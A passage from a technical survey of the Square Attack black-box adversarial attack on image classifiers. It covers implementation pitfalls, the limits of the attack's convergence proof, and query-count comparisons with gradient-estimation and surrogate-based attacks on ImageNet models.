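Torchattacks sets $p$ to 0.8 by default for every task. This is twice the largest value in the sensitivity test, and on a 224-pixel image it makes the first squares 200 pixels wide, which covers most of the picture. Testers using the library on ImageNet should set $p$ themselves, and anyone who publishes a result should report the value.

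### Variation between random seeds

Square Attack makes random choices at every step, so two runs on the same image can end differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated four experiments with ten random seeds, using 1,000 images each time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the seeds.

| Model and limit | Result | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 0.05 | failure rate 0.0% ± 0.0 | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 |
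| ResNet-50, L2 5 | failure rate 0.6% ± 0.1 | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 |
| Adversarially trained MNIST model, L-infinity 0.3 | robust accuracy 87.0% ± 0.1 | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 |
| Adversarially trained MNIST model, L2 2 | robust accuracy 16.0% ± 1.4 | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 |

On ResNet-50, results vary so little between runs that one run is enough. In the ablation, the gap between vertical and horizontal stripes (73 queries against 83) is well outside this variation, but the gap between random squares and random signs (90 against 91) is not.

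Query counts are less reliable on the robust model. Under the L-infinity limit, the average query count has a standard deviation of 47, about 16% of the average, so a single run isn't enough to distinguish two attacks that differ by 50 queries. Robust accuracy under that limit is much steadier. The choice of images adds more uncertainty to it than the seed does, since a robust accuracy of 87% on 1,000 random images has a sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points.

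Some implementations make runs less random than they seem. The L-infinity attack in Torchattacks draws one square and one colour per step and applies them to every image in the batch, so an unlucky sequence of squares can affect many images at once. The library also reuses the same seed unless the tester changes it, so a second run with the default settings isn't an independent repetition.

### Implementation errors and their symptoms

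Square Attack fits in a few dozen lines of code, but most mistakes produce a plausible but wrong result instead of an error message. This can make a model look more or less robust than it is.

Square Attack requires pixel values from 0 to 1. If a tester supplies values from 0 to 255, the clipping step reduces nearly all of them to 1 and turns the photograph almost white. Setting epsilon to 8 instead of 8/255 has a similar effect, because it allows every pixel to become fully black or white. Either error makes nearly every attack succeed at the first query. The opposite error is to set epsilon to 0.05 in code written for the 0 to 255 scale. This allows changes far smaller than one brightness level, so the attack almost never succeeds.

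Many networks also need standardised inputs, which means subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. The model should do this internally, after the attack has changed the image. Tariolle and Yger wrapped all their models this way. Standardising before the attack produces negative values, which the attack clips to zero. Leaving standardisation out lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so the tester should compare that accuracy with the published figure before running the attack.

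This kind of error has affected published results. The code for Bandits left out standardisation when it selected the correctly classified images, so the attack ran on the wrong set of images. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the code, Bandits had a failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16-BN, compared with the 8.4% reported in the original paper.

Measuring the finished perturbation catches most scaling errors. Under an L-infinity limit, the largest change should equal $\epsilon$, and every value in the perturbed image should lie between 0 and 1. Nearly all components should have changed by exactly $\epsilon$, except those that started near 0 or 1. If many are unchanged, the code probably adds $\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$, which moves a component from the edge of its allowed range back to its original value.

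Counting misclassified images as successes makes the attack look stronger and faster. If a model classifies 760 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 304 of those, the success rate is 304 out of 760, or 40%. Including the 240 images the model already misclassified raises the rate to 544 out of 1,000, or 54.4%. It also lowers the average number of queries, because those 240 images need no search. A sign of this mistake is a large group of successes at zero or one query, combined with a high failure rate on the rest. Robust accuracy is 45.6% with either method, so it is the safer figure to compare when it's unclear how someone counted.

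Torchattacks removes misclassified images before the search. It prints query counts only when the tester turns on progress messages, and it doesn't return them with the finished images. The example call in its documentation doesn't run because it sets epsilon twice.

If the schedule doesn't match the query budget, the attack gets weaker without any obvious sign. For example, if a tester allows 1,000 queries but keeps the halving points for 10,000, the squares on a 224-pixel image never get smaller than 18 pixels under the published schedule. The attack still succeeds on easy images, but images that need finer changes are wrongly counted as robust. The tester can catch this by printing the side length at the last query, which should be 2 or 3 pixels for a starting $p$ of 0.05.

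Saturated probabilities, like those of the ballot classifiers mentioned earlier, can stop the search. In a two-class model, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 in single precision when the true class's logit leads by about 18 or more. A square that cuts the lead from 25 to 20 makes progress, but the margin between the probabilities stays at 1, so the attack rejects the square. When this happens, the loss stays constant for hundreds of queries and the starting stripes are still intact at the end.

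Torchattacks avoids the problem by using logits. A tester who can read only probabilities can subtract their logarithms instead, because

$$\log P_y - \log P_k = f_y - f_k,$$

where $P$ stands for the probabilities and $f$ for the logits. The runner-up's probability may be tiny, but a computer can store a number like 0.000000002 accurately even when it can't distinguish one minus that number from 1. The method fails if the service rounds its output to a few decimal places, since the runner-up's probability is then zero and has no logarithm.

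## What the convergence proof covers and why squares work

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify Square Attack with a convergence theorem and two informal arguments about the shape and colour of the squares. The theorem applies to a simplified search, and the actual attack violates several of the theorem's assumptions. The informal arguments better explain why the attack is fast.

### The theorem

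The theorem, Proposition 2 in their paper, concerns a random search that minimises a loss $\ell$ over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, with no ball and no limits on pixel values. At step $t$ the search draws an update $\delta_t$ and moves to $x_t + \delta_t$ if the loss is lower there. There are four assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Between any two points, its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance.
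- The updates average to zero.
- The updates have limited size: $\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \leq A\gamma_t^2$, where $\gamma_t$ is the step size.
- The updates overlap with every direction $v$: $\mathbb{E}|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \geq B\gamma_t\|v\|_2$.

The inner product $\langle \delta_t, v\rangle$ measures how far the update moves the image along $v$. The overlap condition therefore rules out any direction that the updates never explore. For a run of $T$ steps with $\gamma_t = \gamma/\sqrt{T}$, the theorem states that

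$$\min_{0 \leq t \leq T} \mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell(x_t)\|_2 \leq \frac{2}{\gamma B\sqrt{T}}\left(\ell(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,\ell(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 A M}{2}\right).$$

The bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. It applies only to the smallest expected gradient norm in the run, and a tester who sees only scores can't tell which step that was.

### The proof in four steps

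**Smoothness.** The gradient predicts how the loss changes along a straight line, and for a smooth loss the error of that prediction is at most $\frac{M}{2}\|\delta_t\|_2^2$:

$$\ell(x_t + \delta_t) \leq \ell(x_t) + \langle \nabla \ell(x_t), \delta_t\rangle + \frac{M}{2}\|\delta_t\|_2^2.$$

The search accepts a new image only if it is better than the current one, so the loss changes by at most $\min\{0, a\}$, where $a$ is the sum of the last two terms above.

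**Absolute value.** Since $\min\{0,a\} = \frac{1}{2}(a - |a|)$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\ell(x_{t+1}) \leq \ell(x_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\langle \nabla \ell(x_t), \delta_t\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}|\langle \nabla \ell(x_t), \delta_t\rangle| + \tfrac{M}{2}\|\delta_t\|_2^2.$$

The first inner product vanishes on average because the updates average to zero. The overlap condition turns the second into a guaranteed decrease:

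$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x_{t+1}) \leq \mathbb{E}\,\ell(x_t) - \frac{B\gamma_t}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell(x_t)\|_2 + \frac{AM\gamma_t^2}{2}.$$

Adding this inequality over all the steps cancels every loss except the first and the last. The gradient can't stay large throughout, because the total decrease would then exceed the actual drop in the loss. Dividing by the number of steps gives the bound.

Suppose that, according to the gradient, an update is equally likely to raise or lower the loss by 0.10, and that this prediction is off by at most 0.02. If the update lowers the loss, it does so by at least 0.08. If it raises the loss, the search rejects it and the loss stays the same. The average decrease is therefore at least 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 that the third step of the proof guarantees.

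Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, had already used the same overlap condition for a search that queries $x + \alpha s$ and $x - \alpha s$ and keeps the best of those two points and $x$. With suitable random directions, the number of queries it needs to reach a gradient norm of $\eta$ grows as $n/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the number of components. The best bound they cite for deterministic direct search, which may have to try a full set of directions at every step, grows as $n^2/\eta^2$.

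### A checkerboard breaks the overlap condition

To show that using a single sign per colour channel breaks the overlap condition, Andriushchenko and colleagues look for a direction $v$ at right angles to every 2 by 2 square. The checkerboard $v_{k,l} = (-1)^{k+l}$, for row $k$ and column $l$, is such a direction, but they print it as $(-1)^{kl}$, which is not.

| Row, column | $(-1)^{kl}$ | $(-1)^{k+l}$ |
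|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1, 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2, 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2, 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 |

Every 2 by 2 window has exactly one position where both coordinates are odd, so the printed pattern always sums to 2 over the window. With three colour channels, the pattern's overlap with an update is at least $4\epsilon$. The checkerboard sums to zero in every window, so its overlap is always zero and no positive $B$ can satisfy the condition. The paper's calculation adds two plus ones and two minus ones, which matches the checkerboard, so the exponent is probably a misprint. The conclusion holds with the corrected direction.

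Larger squares have the same problem as 2 by 2 squares. On a 224-pixel image, a 50-pixel square has 175² = 30,625 possible positions, but each channel has 50,176 pixels. Requiring $v$ to sum to zero in every position gives 30,625 linear equations in 50,176 unknowns, which leaves at least 19,551 independent directions that no such square can explore. The same count shows that the condition fails for every square larger than one pixel. On CIFAR-10, with a starting $p$ of 0.3, the squares shrink to a single pixel after 8,000 queries, and the condition holds only from that point.

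This weakens the guarantee more than it weakens the attack. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so a real gradient is unlikely to lie mostly in these directions.

### Independent signs restore it

The condition does hold if every pixel and channel in the window gets its own random sign. The proof uses the Khintchine inequality, which states that for fixed numbers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and independent random signs $\rho_i$,

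$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i a_i\Big| \geq \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|a\|_2.$$

Random signs can't cancel the $a_i$ every time, however the values are arranged. For the four values of a 2 by 2 checkerboard, the sum has an average absolute value of 1.5, and the inequality's lower bound is 1.41. Each sign moves its pixel by $2\epsilon$, so the average overlap is $3\epsilon$ in one channel instead of zero.

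The inequality gives an overlap of at least $\sqrt{2}\epsilon$ times the length of the part of $v$ inside the window. Averaging over positions then brings in the chance that the window covers a given pixel. For an image $w$ pixels wide with $c$ channels,

$$\mathbb{E}|\langle \delta, v\rangle| \geq \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon h^2}{w^2}\|v\|_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_2^2 = 4c\epsilon^2h^2.$$

In this proof, windows wrap around the edges of the image so that all pixels are about equally likely to be covered, but the squares in the real attack don't wrap. A 50-pixel-wide square on a 224-pixel-wide image covers a given corner pixel in one of its 30,625 positions, compared with about one in 20 when windows wrap. Without wrapping, the condition still holds, but the guaranteed overlap can be about 1,500 times smaller.

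Even with wrapping, the theorem doesn't explain why squares need so few queries. With the best choice of $\gamma$, it requires a number of steps proportional to $A/B^2$. This ratio is about 6.0 million for 50-pixel windows with independent signs. For Gaussian noise over the whole image, the overlap that Bergou and colleagues calculate gives about 236,000, so by this measure the windows need about 26 times as many steps. Removing all the slack in the Khintchine inequality would reduce the factor only to about 13. The theorem has to cover the case of a gradient concentrated on a single pixel, which a small window usually misses.

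### Clipping and the wrong measure of success

Square Attack clips every candidate to the ball, which breaks the zero-mean assumption. A value at the top of its range can be assigned a change of $\pm 2\epsilon$, but after clipping it either stays where it is or falls by $2\epsilon$. Its average change is $-\epsilon$, so the term that vanished in the third step of the proof is no longer zero.

Under a limit, the gradient may also never vanish. A linear loss with slopes of 3, −1 and 0.5 is lowest at a corner of the L-infinity ball, where its gradient still has a length of 3.2. The natural measure for such problems is the steepest decrease available without leaving the allowed set $\mathcal{D}$:

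$$\chi(x) = \max_{x+v \in \mathcal{D},\ \|v\|_2 \leq 1} -\langle \nabla \ell(x), v\rangle.$$

At the best corner, $\chi$ is zero because every allowed move raises the loss. *Stochastic Direct Search Method for Blind Resource Allocation* (2022) uses this measure to analyse direct search with noisy evaluations and linear constraints. The L-infinity ball and the limits on pixel values are linear constraints, but the analysis relies on strong convexity, which a neural network's loss lacks. *Refining asymptotic complexity bounds for nonconvex optimization methods* (2024) notes that constraints often don't change the order of the evaluation bounds, provided the measure suits the constraints. Clipping may therefore be the easiest gap in the proof to close for the L-infinity version. The L2 ball has a curved boundary, and Andriushchenko and colleagues call the L2 version significantly harder to analyse.

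### Steps that cannot shrink

The theorem requires updates that get smaller as the planned run gets longer, but Square Attack always proposes changes of $2\epsilon$. A search with fixed steps can stall. For example, if the loss is $x^2$ and the search is at 0.03, a step of 0.10 leads to 0.13 or −0.07, and the loss is higher at both points. Bergou and colleagues prove convergence to a gradient norm of $\eta$ with a fixed step only when the step is shorter than $2B\eta/M$ (taking $A = 1$), so a smaller $\eta$ requires a shorter step.

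Andriushchenko and colleagues reasonably compare the shrinking squares to the shrinking steps of gradient methods, but the theorem still doesn't cover them. Halving the side of a square halves the length of the update and cuts the chance of covering a given pixel to a quarter. The guaranteed overlap falls by a factor of four, but the theorem allows only a factor of two.

If the square size is fixed and queries are unlimited, the search converges in a weaker sense: it eventually reaches an image that no single square can improve. This is because each component has only two possible values after clipping, so the number of images is finite, and the search accepts only improvements. Confirming that no 50-pixel square can improve a 224-pixel image would mean testing 30,625 positions in eight colours, or 245,000 candidates, far more than the usual 10,000 queries.

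Even 245,000 failures wouldn't show that the gradient is small. In *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods*, Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024) explain when failures are informative in ordinary direct search. The directions must form a positive spanning set, which means that any given vector is less than 90 degrees from at least one of them. If all of them fail at a small step size $\alpha$, the gradient is small. The squares don't form such a set, because the checkerboard is at right angles to all of them.

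A tester might try to fix the problem by making the step size depend on earlier results, but this can also fail. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Non-convergence Analysis of Probabilistic Direct Search*, study a search that multiplies its step by $\gamma_+ \geq 1$ after a success and by $\theta < 1$ after a failure. If it tries $m$ directions per step, drawn uniformly from a sphere, it can fail to converge even on convex functions when

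$$m < \log_2\left(1 - \frac{\log\theta}{\log\gamma_+}\right).$$

The steps may then shrink so fast that the search stops short of the minimum. In one test on a two-dimensional bowl-shaped function, with a threshold of 2.14 and two directions tried per step, many of the 10,000 runs ended far from the minimum. For a search with one direction per step, like Square Attack, the inequality holds when $\theta\gamma_+ < 1$, so doubling the step after a success and cutting it to a third after a failure is unsafe. The result doesn't apply to Square Attack, whose schedule depends only on the number of queries, but it is a useful warning for anyone designing an adaptive version.

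### Kinks, flat regions and altered scores

Many networks are not smooth. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kink at zero. The margin loss can add kinks even when the network is smooth, because its slope can jump when a different class moves into second place. Dzahini and colleagues describe guarantees for non-smooth functions based on Clarke stationarity, a generalisation of a zero gradient. This property is weak, since the function $-|x|$ is Clarke stationary at zero even though moving in either direction lowers it.

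The gradient can also vanish at an image that is still classified correctly, because the loss may be flat or at a local minimum while the margin is positive. An attack needs only a negative margin, and most attacks on normally trained models reach one while the gradient may still be large.

El Bakkali El Kadi and Saadi (2025) strengthen the unconstrained result in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm*. They prove that the gradient at the latest point of Bergou and colleagues' search goes to zero with probability one, whereas the earlier theorem covered only the best point along the way. They still assume a smooth loss and no constraints.

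Noisy or altered scores undermine the second step of the proof, since the search may accept an image with a higher true loss. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how often the search decides wrongly when a defence alters the scores. If the gradient of the altered loss makes an angle $\phi$ with the true gradient, the probability of a wrong decision is at least $\phi/\pi$, minus a correction that approaches zero as the steps shrink. Ignoring this correction, at least 25% of decisions are wrong at an angle of 45 degrees, and at least 50% at 90 degrees.

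Their theorem assumes Gaussian directions, and its correction grows with the step length and the number of components. For steps as large as Square Attack's, the bound may guarantee nothing. None of these later results covers clipped squares of fixed height on an ordinary network, so support for the attack as people run it has to come from experiments and the informal arguments.

### Squares and convolution filters

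The first informal argument for using squares is based on the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the results. A perturbation can change an output most when it covers all the pixels under the filter, because every weight then contributes.

Proposition 3 of the Square Attack paper states that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to one contains the largest number of complete filter positions. An $a$ by $b$ rectangle contains $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ positions of an $s$ by $s$ filter if both sides are at least $s$. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, the counts are:

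| Shape | Complete filter positions |
|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 16 |
| 4 by 9 | 14 |
| 3 by 12 | 10 |
| 2 by 18 | 0 |

The proof starts with a shape that covers a single filter position and grows it by adding strips of pixels. A strip adds more positions per pixel when it lies along the rectangle's longer side. This lengthens the shorter side, so the shape stays close to a square.

The proposition counts positions, not how much the output changes. A 3 by 12 rectangle covers some positions completely, so its upper limit on the largest single change is the same as the square's. The square only offers more places to reach that limit. Reaching it also requires signs that match the filter's weights, but Square Attack uses one sign per channel. If a filter's weights add up to zero in each channel, as in a simple edge detector, the square changes the output only where the filter crosses the square's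 border, apart from the effects of clipping.

The advantage over rectangles also nearly disappears at the sizes used early in an attack. A 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside a 50 by 50 square at 2,304 positions and inside a 25 by 100 rectangle at 2,254, a difference of about 2%. The proposition can therefore explain little of the difference between squares and rectangles in the ablation. It also doesn't apply directly to transformers, which lack small convolution filters.

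It is more convincing as an explanation of why scattered pixels do badly. If an update changes a random 5% of the pixels, the chance that it covers all nine pixels under a given filter is about 2 in a trillion.

### One sign and a locally constant gradient

The second argument explains why each channel of a square has a single sign. In the theorem's inequality, a larger overlap with the gradient means a larger expected decrease. Suppose the slopes in an $h$ by $h$ window of one channel are all equal to 1. With a single sign, all the contributions add up, and the overlap is always

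$$2\epsilon h^2.$$

When the signs are independent, most of them cancel. The average size of a sum of $h^2$ random signs is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,h$, so the average overlap is about $1.6\epsilon h$. For $h = 8$, the overlap is $128\epsilon$ with one sign and about $13\epsilon$ with independent signs. Both updates have the same length, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the signs are arranged.

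A single sign can do better even when the slopes don't all agree. If 48 of the 64 slopes are +1 and 16 are −1, it gives an overlap of $64\epsilon$, about five times the figure for independent signs. The two methods break even when about 55% of the slopes agree. If the slopes have random signs, both methods have the same average overlap. A single sign is worse only when positive and negative slopes cancel more evenly than they would by chance, as in a checkerboard.

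The argument predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. In the theorem's bound, ten times the overlap would cut the number of steps to a hundredth, but in the ablation, using a single sign per channel only halved the average number of queries. Real gradients vary within a window, and steps of $2\epsilon$ are long enough for the gradient to change along the way.

The argument correctly predicts that a single sign helps much less when the pixels are scattered, because distant parts of an image often have gradients of opposite sign and their contributions tend to cancel. But it can't explain why squares beat scattered pixels when both use independent signs, since their average overlap with a gradient of constant magnitude is then the same. The filter argument is the better candidate for explaining that result, because squares concentrate the change on fewer of the first layer's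 outputs, and each of those outputs can change more.

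## Choosing between direct search and gradient estimation

Square Attack needs far fewer queries than gradient estimation when a tester has a fixed L-infinity radius and will accept any wrong class from a normally trained model. The case for using it is weaker on other tasks, and this difference may not show in tables of average query counts.

### The main ImageNet comparison

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on three normally trained ImageNet models, using 1,000 images, an L-infinity radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries for successful attacks. The evolution strategies come from Meunier and colleagues.

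| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Evolution strategy, corners only | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| Evolution strategy, whole ball | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | not reported | not reported |
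| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |

The figures for Parsimonious and the evolution strategies come from earlier papers, so the rows don't all cover the same images.

Square Attack has the lowest average query count on every model. SignHunter's average is 1.8 to 3 times as high, and Bandits' is 5 to 13 times as high. No attack has a lower failure rate. Another attack does better only on the median for Inception v3, where the corners-only evolution strategy takes 20 queries and Square Attack takes 24. Failures are too rare to affect the ranking. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the Inception v3 average from 197 to about 226 for Square Attack and from 957 to about 1,260 for Bandits.

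The median on VGG-16-BN is 1 query because the starting stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successes. The remaining successes took at least 61 queries on average, which brings the overall average to 31.

The stripes are this effective partly because the radius is large. At a radius of 4/255, less than a third of 0.05, Square Attack's median query count rises from 1 to 115 on VGG, from 11 to 213 on ResNet-50 and from 24 to 391 on Inception v3. Its failure rate on Inception v3 rises from 0.3% to 5.4%. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran no other attack at this radius. Oe and colleagues did, and in their tests Square Attack beat SignHunter on a normally trained ResNet-50 by only about four percentage points.

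All the attacks in the table succeed on at least 96% of images, so the comparison mainly measures speed on easy models. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, warns that results from easy settings, such as untargeted attacks and normally trained models, may not carry over to harder ones.

### When the lower average belongs to the weaker attack

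In the L2 test on Inception v3, with a radius of 5, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. These averages are misleading because they make SimBA-DCT look like the better attack, which it does not when the other columns are included. The last column counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average, successes only | Average on images all three attacks solved | Average with failures charged |
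|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | about 3,970 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | about 1,730 |

The third attack was Bandits, which failed on 9.8% of images.

SimBA-DCT's average query count excludes the third of the images on which it failed. Square Attack succeeded on most of those images but needed many queries, which raised its own average. Out of 1,000 images, Square Attack would succeed on 929 and SimBA-DCT on 645. If Square Attack succeeded on all of those 645, its other 284 successes took about 2,800 queries each on average. This assumption is probably close to the truth, because SimBA-DCT's average barely changes when it includes only the images on which both attacks succeeded.

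SimBA-DCT's average query count also has a ceiling. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack without a limit on the perturbation's norm and counted any result above 5 as a failure. At the usual step size, the norm can reach 5 after roughly 900 queries, so an image that needed 2,000 would count as a failure and be left out of the average.

Lord and colleagues criticise this procedure, so the 35.5% probably overstates SimBA's weakness. The averages on the common images are more reliable, and Square Attack still does almost twice as well by that measure.

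A common set is also biased, because the weakest attack largely determines which images are in it. Here it excludes more than a third of the images, including most of the hard ones. A curve of success rate against query limit avoids both problems because it includes every image at every limit. Lord and colleagues plot such curves and report medians instead of averages.

### Where the savings come from

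Direct search may need few queries because each one tests a complete candidate. This should help most on easy images, which is consistent with Square Attack's median of 24 queries on Inception v3, against 218 for Bandits. But testing candidates is evidently not enough by itself, because SimBA also tests one with every query and did worse than Bandits under the L2 limit on ResNet-50. SimBA's median was 467 queries against 392, and it failed on 12.7% of images against 6.8%.

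Square Attack also uses the full radius from the start, while SimBA builds up its perturbation step by step. On the common images for ResNet-50, SimBA's median of 446 queries corresponds to about 300 accepted steps, or an L2 norm of about 3.5. Square Attack starts at a norm of about 5 and has a median of 116 queries.

Comparing the two evolution strategies roughly tests the same idea under the L-infinity limit. On Inception v3, the corners-only version used a median of 20 queries and had a failure rate of 2.3%, while the whole-ball version used a median of 259 and had a failure rate of 0.8%. The two also used different sampling algorithms, so the restriction to corners may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that large changes speed up the attack on easy images without helping on hard ones.

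A third advantage is that Square Attack needs little tuning. Gradient estimators can depend heavily on their settings, as Lord and colleagues found with P-RGF, which estimates gradients with help from a surrogate model. When they gave P-RGF the default settings of ODS-RGF, a later method that had seemed clearly better, its median on ResNet-50 fell from 62 queries to 16. The median for ODS-RGF was 33.

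Published comparisons may therefore understate the performance of gradient estimators that were not tuned for the task. In the main ImageNet comparison, for example, Bandits ran with its suggested settings. Working well without tuning is still an advantage for a tester who can't do trial runs on the target. Square Attack has less of this advantage in targeted attacks, where it needs a different loss and a much smaller starting square.

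### The search rule and the image prior

The remaining explanation is that Square Attack's changes suit images and image classifiers. This kind of built-in knowledge is called an image prior, and the tiles in Bandits are another example. Comparing Bandits' result on ResNet-50 with the ablation of Square Attack gives a rough idea of how much the search rule and the prior each contribute.

| Attack | Image prior | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
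|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | fixed tiles | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| Random search with scattered pixels and random starting signs | none | 0.0% | 393 | 132 |
| Random search with single-colour squares and random starting signs | squares | 0.0% | 91 | 26 |
| Square Attack | squares and stripes | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

Random search without an image prior needs about half as many queries on average as Bandits, which has one. The medians are almost the same, so the search rule and the use of the full radius mainly save queries on hard images. Adding squares and stripes cuts the average by a factor of 5.4 and the median by a factor of 12, so most of Square Attack's advantage on this model comes from the image prior.

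The comparison understates how much of the gain comes from the search rule, because tiles help Bandits. In the tests by Ilyas and colleagues on Inception v3, adding tiles reduced the average number of queries by a factor of about 1.8, counting failed attacks. If tiles help as much on ResNet-50, Bandits without tiles would need about 3.3 times as many queries as random search without a prior. That gain is substantial but smaller than the gain from squares and stripes.

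Lord and colleagues take a similar view of the prior, describing the stripes and squares as a hand-made collection of features that people already knew were likely to fool convolutional networks. On this view, Square Attack is fast because its designers did part of the search in advance.

If so, it should lose its lead when the search no longer takes place in pixels. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns a compact array of numbers, called a latent, into a picture over a series of steps. Their method converts a photograph into a partly noisy latent, then runs a score-based attack on the latent at the start and after each of the last five steps. Each of these six runs gets 60 queries, so an image takes at most 360.

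They ran six attacks this way against 11 ImageNet classifiers, whose average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.4%.

| Attack on the latent | Average accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| ZO-SignSGD | 21.3% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% |
| NES | 24.2% |
| Bandits | 26.6% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% |
| SimBA | 79.6% |

In this setting, where attacks change an image generator's latent, the gradient estimators beat Square Attack. The generator turns changes to the latent into natural-looking changes to the picture, so every method gets an image prior, and squares and stripes lose most of their advantage. Doubling the queries per step lowered accuracy for all six attacks, but Square Attack and SimBA remained the weakest.

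SignHunter, a direct search, did about as well as the gradient estimators. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing all the latent values at once works better than changing a few. The experiment also differs from an ordinary robustness test in setting no limit on how far the pixels may move and allowing each attack only 60 queries before the generator alters the latent again. It supports the idea that Square Attack's lead depends on its prior, but doesn't show how attacks would rank inside an L-infinity ball of pixels.

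### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Inception v3 and a random target class for each image. They allowed 100,000 queries per image on 1,000 images under the L-infinity limit of 0.05, and 60,000 queries per image on 200 images under the L2 limit of 5. SignHunter ran on only 100 images. They took the L-infinity figures for Bandits, Parsimonious and the evolution strategy from Meunier and colleagues.

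| Limit | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Square Attack | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| | Evolution strategy, whole ball | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| | Parsimonious | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| | SignHunter | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| | Bandits | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| L2 | Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
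| | Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

In the targeted test under the L-infinity limit, Square Attack still needs the fewest queries. But its average is 23 times higher than in the untargeted test, and the evolution strategy needs only about 1.5 times as many queries as Square Attack does.

Under the L2 limit, Square Attack has the lowest average query count over successful attacks but fails most often. If each failure counts as 60,000 queries, the averages are about 30,200 for Bandits, 33,300 for Square Attack and 38,100 for SimBA-DCT. Bandits is therefore the better choice on this evidence, but the evidence is thin because, with 200 images, a gap of nine percentage points in the failure rate is only about twice its standard error.

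### Small perturbations and incomplete scores

Suya and colleagues conclude that gradient estimation tends to do better at finding the smallest perturbation that fools a model, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better at finding any such perturbation within a fixed radius, especially under L-infinity. Both works they cite for the first claim use only predicted labels, so they are indirect evidence about score-based attacks.

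Square Attack is awkward for finding the smallest successful radius because it always uses the full radius it is given and stops at the first success. A tester would have to rerun it at different radii. Searching between 0 and 0.05 to the nearest 0.001 takes about six runs if each run halves the remaining range, and any run at too small a radius uses up its whole query budget.

Square Attack also loses much of its advantage when a service hides most of its scores. Suya and colleagues adapted it to targeted attacks where the attacker sees only the top class and its probability. With up to 100,000 queries, it clearly beat the version of NES that Ilyas and colleagues designed for this setting. But the Sign Flip Attack, which uses only the predicted label, mostly beat the adapted Square Attack. A tester who can see only some of the scores should therefore include a label-only attack in any comparison,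 even though it ignores those scores.

### When a surrogate is available

A surrogate model can save more queries than any choice of search rule. With a single surrogate, Lord and colleagues' GFCS method needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16 and 18 on Inception v3. When the surrogate's gradient fails, GFCS switches to random combinations of the surrogate's class-score gradients. Without this fallback, the success rate on Inception v3 fell from 98.60% to 38.25%. The L2 limits in these tests were about 12 and 16, so the query counts aren't comparable with those at a limit of 5.

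GFCS tests its steps the same way SimBA does, so a tester who has a surrogate model can keep using direct search and change only the source of the search directions.

Comparing an attack that uses a surrogate with one that doesn't can make the wrong attack look better. ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates, had beaten Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues repeated the test with a simple extension of Square Attack that they call Hybrid-Square. Hybrid-Square first makes adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the target, then runs Square Attack on the images where this fails.

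| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needs about a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. If each example made on the surrogates takes one query to test, we would expect an average of 117 queries when about 5% of images need a full run of Square Attack. Those images are probably harder than average, so the true share may be smaller.

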